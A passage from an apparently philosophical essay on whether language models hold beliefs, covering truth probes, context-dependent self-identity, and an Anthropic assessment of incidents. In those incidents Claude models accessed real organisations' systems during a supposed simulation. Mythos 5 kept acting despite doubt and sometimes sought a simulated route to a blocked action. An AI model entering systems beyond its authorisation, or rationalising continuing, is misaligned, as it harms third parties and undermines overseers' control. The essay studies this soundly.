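Accuracy requires the state to be mostly right about matters on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs. The beliefs are meant to explain the model's success, and largely false beliefs would be unlikely to explain it. But a probe can reach high accuracy by detecting something other than truth. One team found a state that seemed to distinguish true sentences from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann then added sentences containing "not", such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve.

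Coherence requires the state to treat related sentences consistently. If it assigns a probability of 0.9 to "Paris is in France", it should assign about 0.1 to "Paris is not in France", and rephrasing either sentence should make little difference. Researchers can test this without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to one. But a state could be just as coherent if it tracked something other than truth, such as what most Westerners believe.

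Uniformity requires the same kind of state to represent truth across different subjects, so that a probe trained on sentences about cities also works on sentences about plants. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they want this partly because it is convenient for people who study models. The evidence they cite is slightly against models meeting this requirement, since the pattern for truth seems to differ even between positive and negative sentences about cities.

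Use requires the model to rely on the state when producing text. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. Researchers might alter the state that marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, so that it marks the claim as false. If the model then recommended a newspaper instead, this would be evidence that the state had guided its advice.

An image classifier's pattern for dogs does well on accuracy and has a very limited use, but coherence hardly applies to it, because the network can't combine "dog" with "not" or "and". The four standards therefore support a distinction between classifiers and language models. But they don't cover everything in premise 2. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs should change over time, and a state could meet all four standards without ever prompting a question. A language agent's stored sentences, by contrast,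 could guide inquiry and revision even if no probe found a uniform pattern for truth inside the network.

### Beliefs that change with the conversation

The stability of a model's beliefs matters more for premise 1, which requires the same state to work across many situations. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, conclude that language models' beliefs are unstable and depend on context far more than those of animals or people. In one test, they gave Google's Gemini an instruction stating that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini kept to this so firmly that they think the instruction had really changed its belief about what it was. Asking it only to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect.

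In one respect, this looks like good updating, because Gemini has little independent evidence about which company made it and can reasonably accept a plain statement. But in another conversation, without that statement, it will say that it is Gemini, so the attribution "it believes that it is Qwen" helps to predict its behaviour only within the first conversation. By contrast, the man with amnesia still believes that his sister lives in Leeds when he goes from the telephone to the ticket office.

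Smith and colleagues also explain why it is hard to infer a model's beliefs from its actions. Observers can usually assume that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, and work out what it must believe. Researchers are unsure what a language model wants, if anything, so they have to guess at both the belief and the desire. This is Bennett's problem of explanations that can be made to fit any behaviour. Chatbots are even harder to interpret because they do almost nothing except make statements, which nobody can compare with their actions. Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that use tools, since their actions can contradict their statements.

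### Testing what a model believes

Suppose a model stopped after its first attempt at a research task and rated the result above better work by a person. A natural explanation for both the stopping and the high rating is that it believed its first attempt was good enough. But each can also be explained without beliefs. Training may have rewarded the model for finishing, and the model may give higher ratings to text that it can easily predict. To test whether the belief explains anything more, researchers could give the model clear evidence that its first attempt contained a mistake. If it had stopped because it believed the work was good, it should start again and also lower its rating. If it did only one of these, a single belief would be a poor explanation of both the stopping and the rating.

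*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, discusses tests in which its Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems. Their instructions described the exercise as a simulation with no internet connection, but a setup mistake gave them one. Anthropic first reported that Claude seemed to have acted as it did because it believed the targets were part of the simulation. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements.

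Anthropic was most concerned about a model called Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident by itself, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly described incoming evidence as real after only about 1% of its actions. So the model could recognise the evidence, but what it had already written and done seems to have affected how it interpreted that evidence.

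Anthropic also reran the model from particular points in the record with altered evidence. At one of these points, when there were stronger signs that the internet was real, the model wrote that its target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. Yet it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns both with and without the stronger signs. When a line stated outright that the target was a live system on the public internet, the model never took the action it had been about to take, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

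Mythos 5's behavior is better explained by supposing that it thought a simulation was likely, wanted to finish the task, and accepted the risk of being wrong. This would explain why it continued under mild doubt and stopped when it was nearly certain that the systems were real. If it had simply believed that everything was simulated, evidence that changed what it said should also have changed what it did, and being told outright that the systems were real should have made no difference if it already knew and didn't care. This explanation doesn't account for why separate copies judged the same evidence so differently. To explain that, Anthropic also proposes a bias towards whatever justifies continuing.

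Some of the behaviour may not require belief. When Anthropic inserted a reminder to leave other systems alone immediately before the model's next step, the model stopped in 90% of reruns, but it stopped in only 40% when three of its own steps came after the reminder. The reminder was the same, and no new evidence had arrived. This is much what we would expect if the model tends to continue in the direction of the most recent text, just as a model that has written "fox" once becomes more likely to write it again. Anthropic warns that its reruns are imperfect copies of the original situation, and that other language models did much of the grading.

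Another of the incidents gives a better example of a belief that explains behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was a permitted part of the exercise and almost never questioned this. If that assumption was guiding its actions, evidence about permission should change them. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often.
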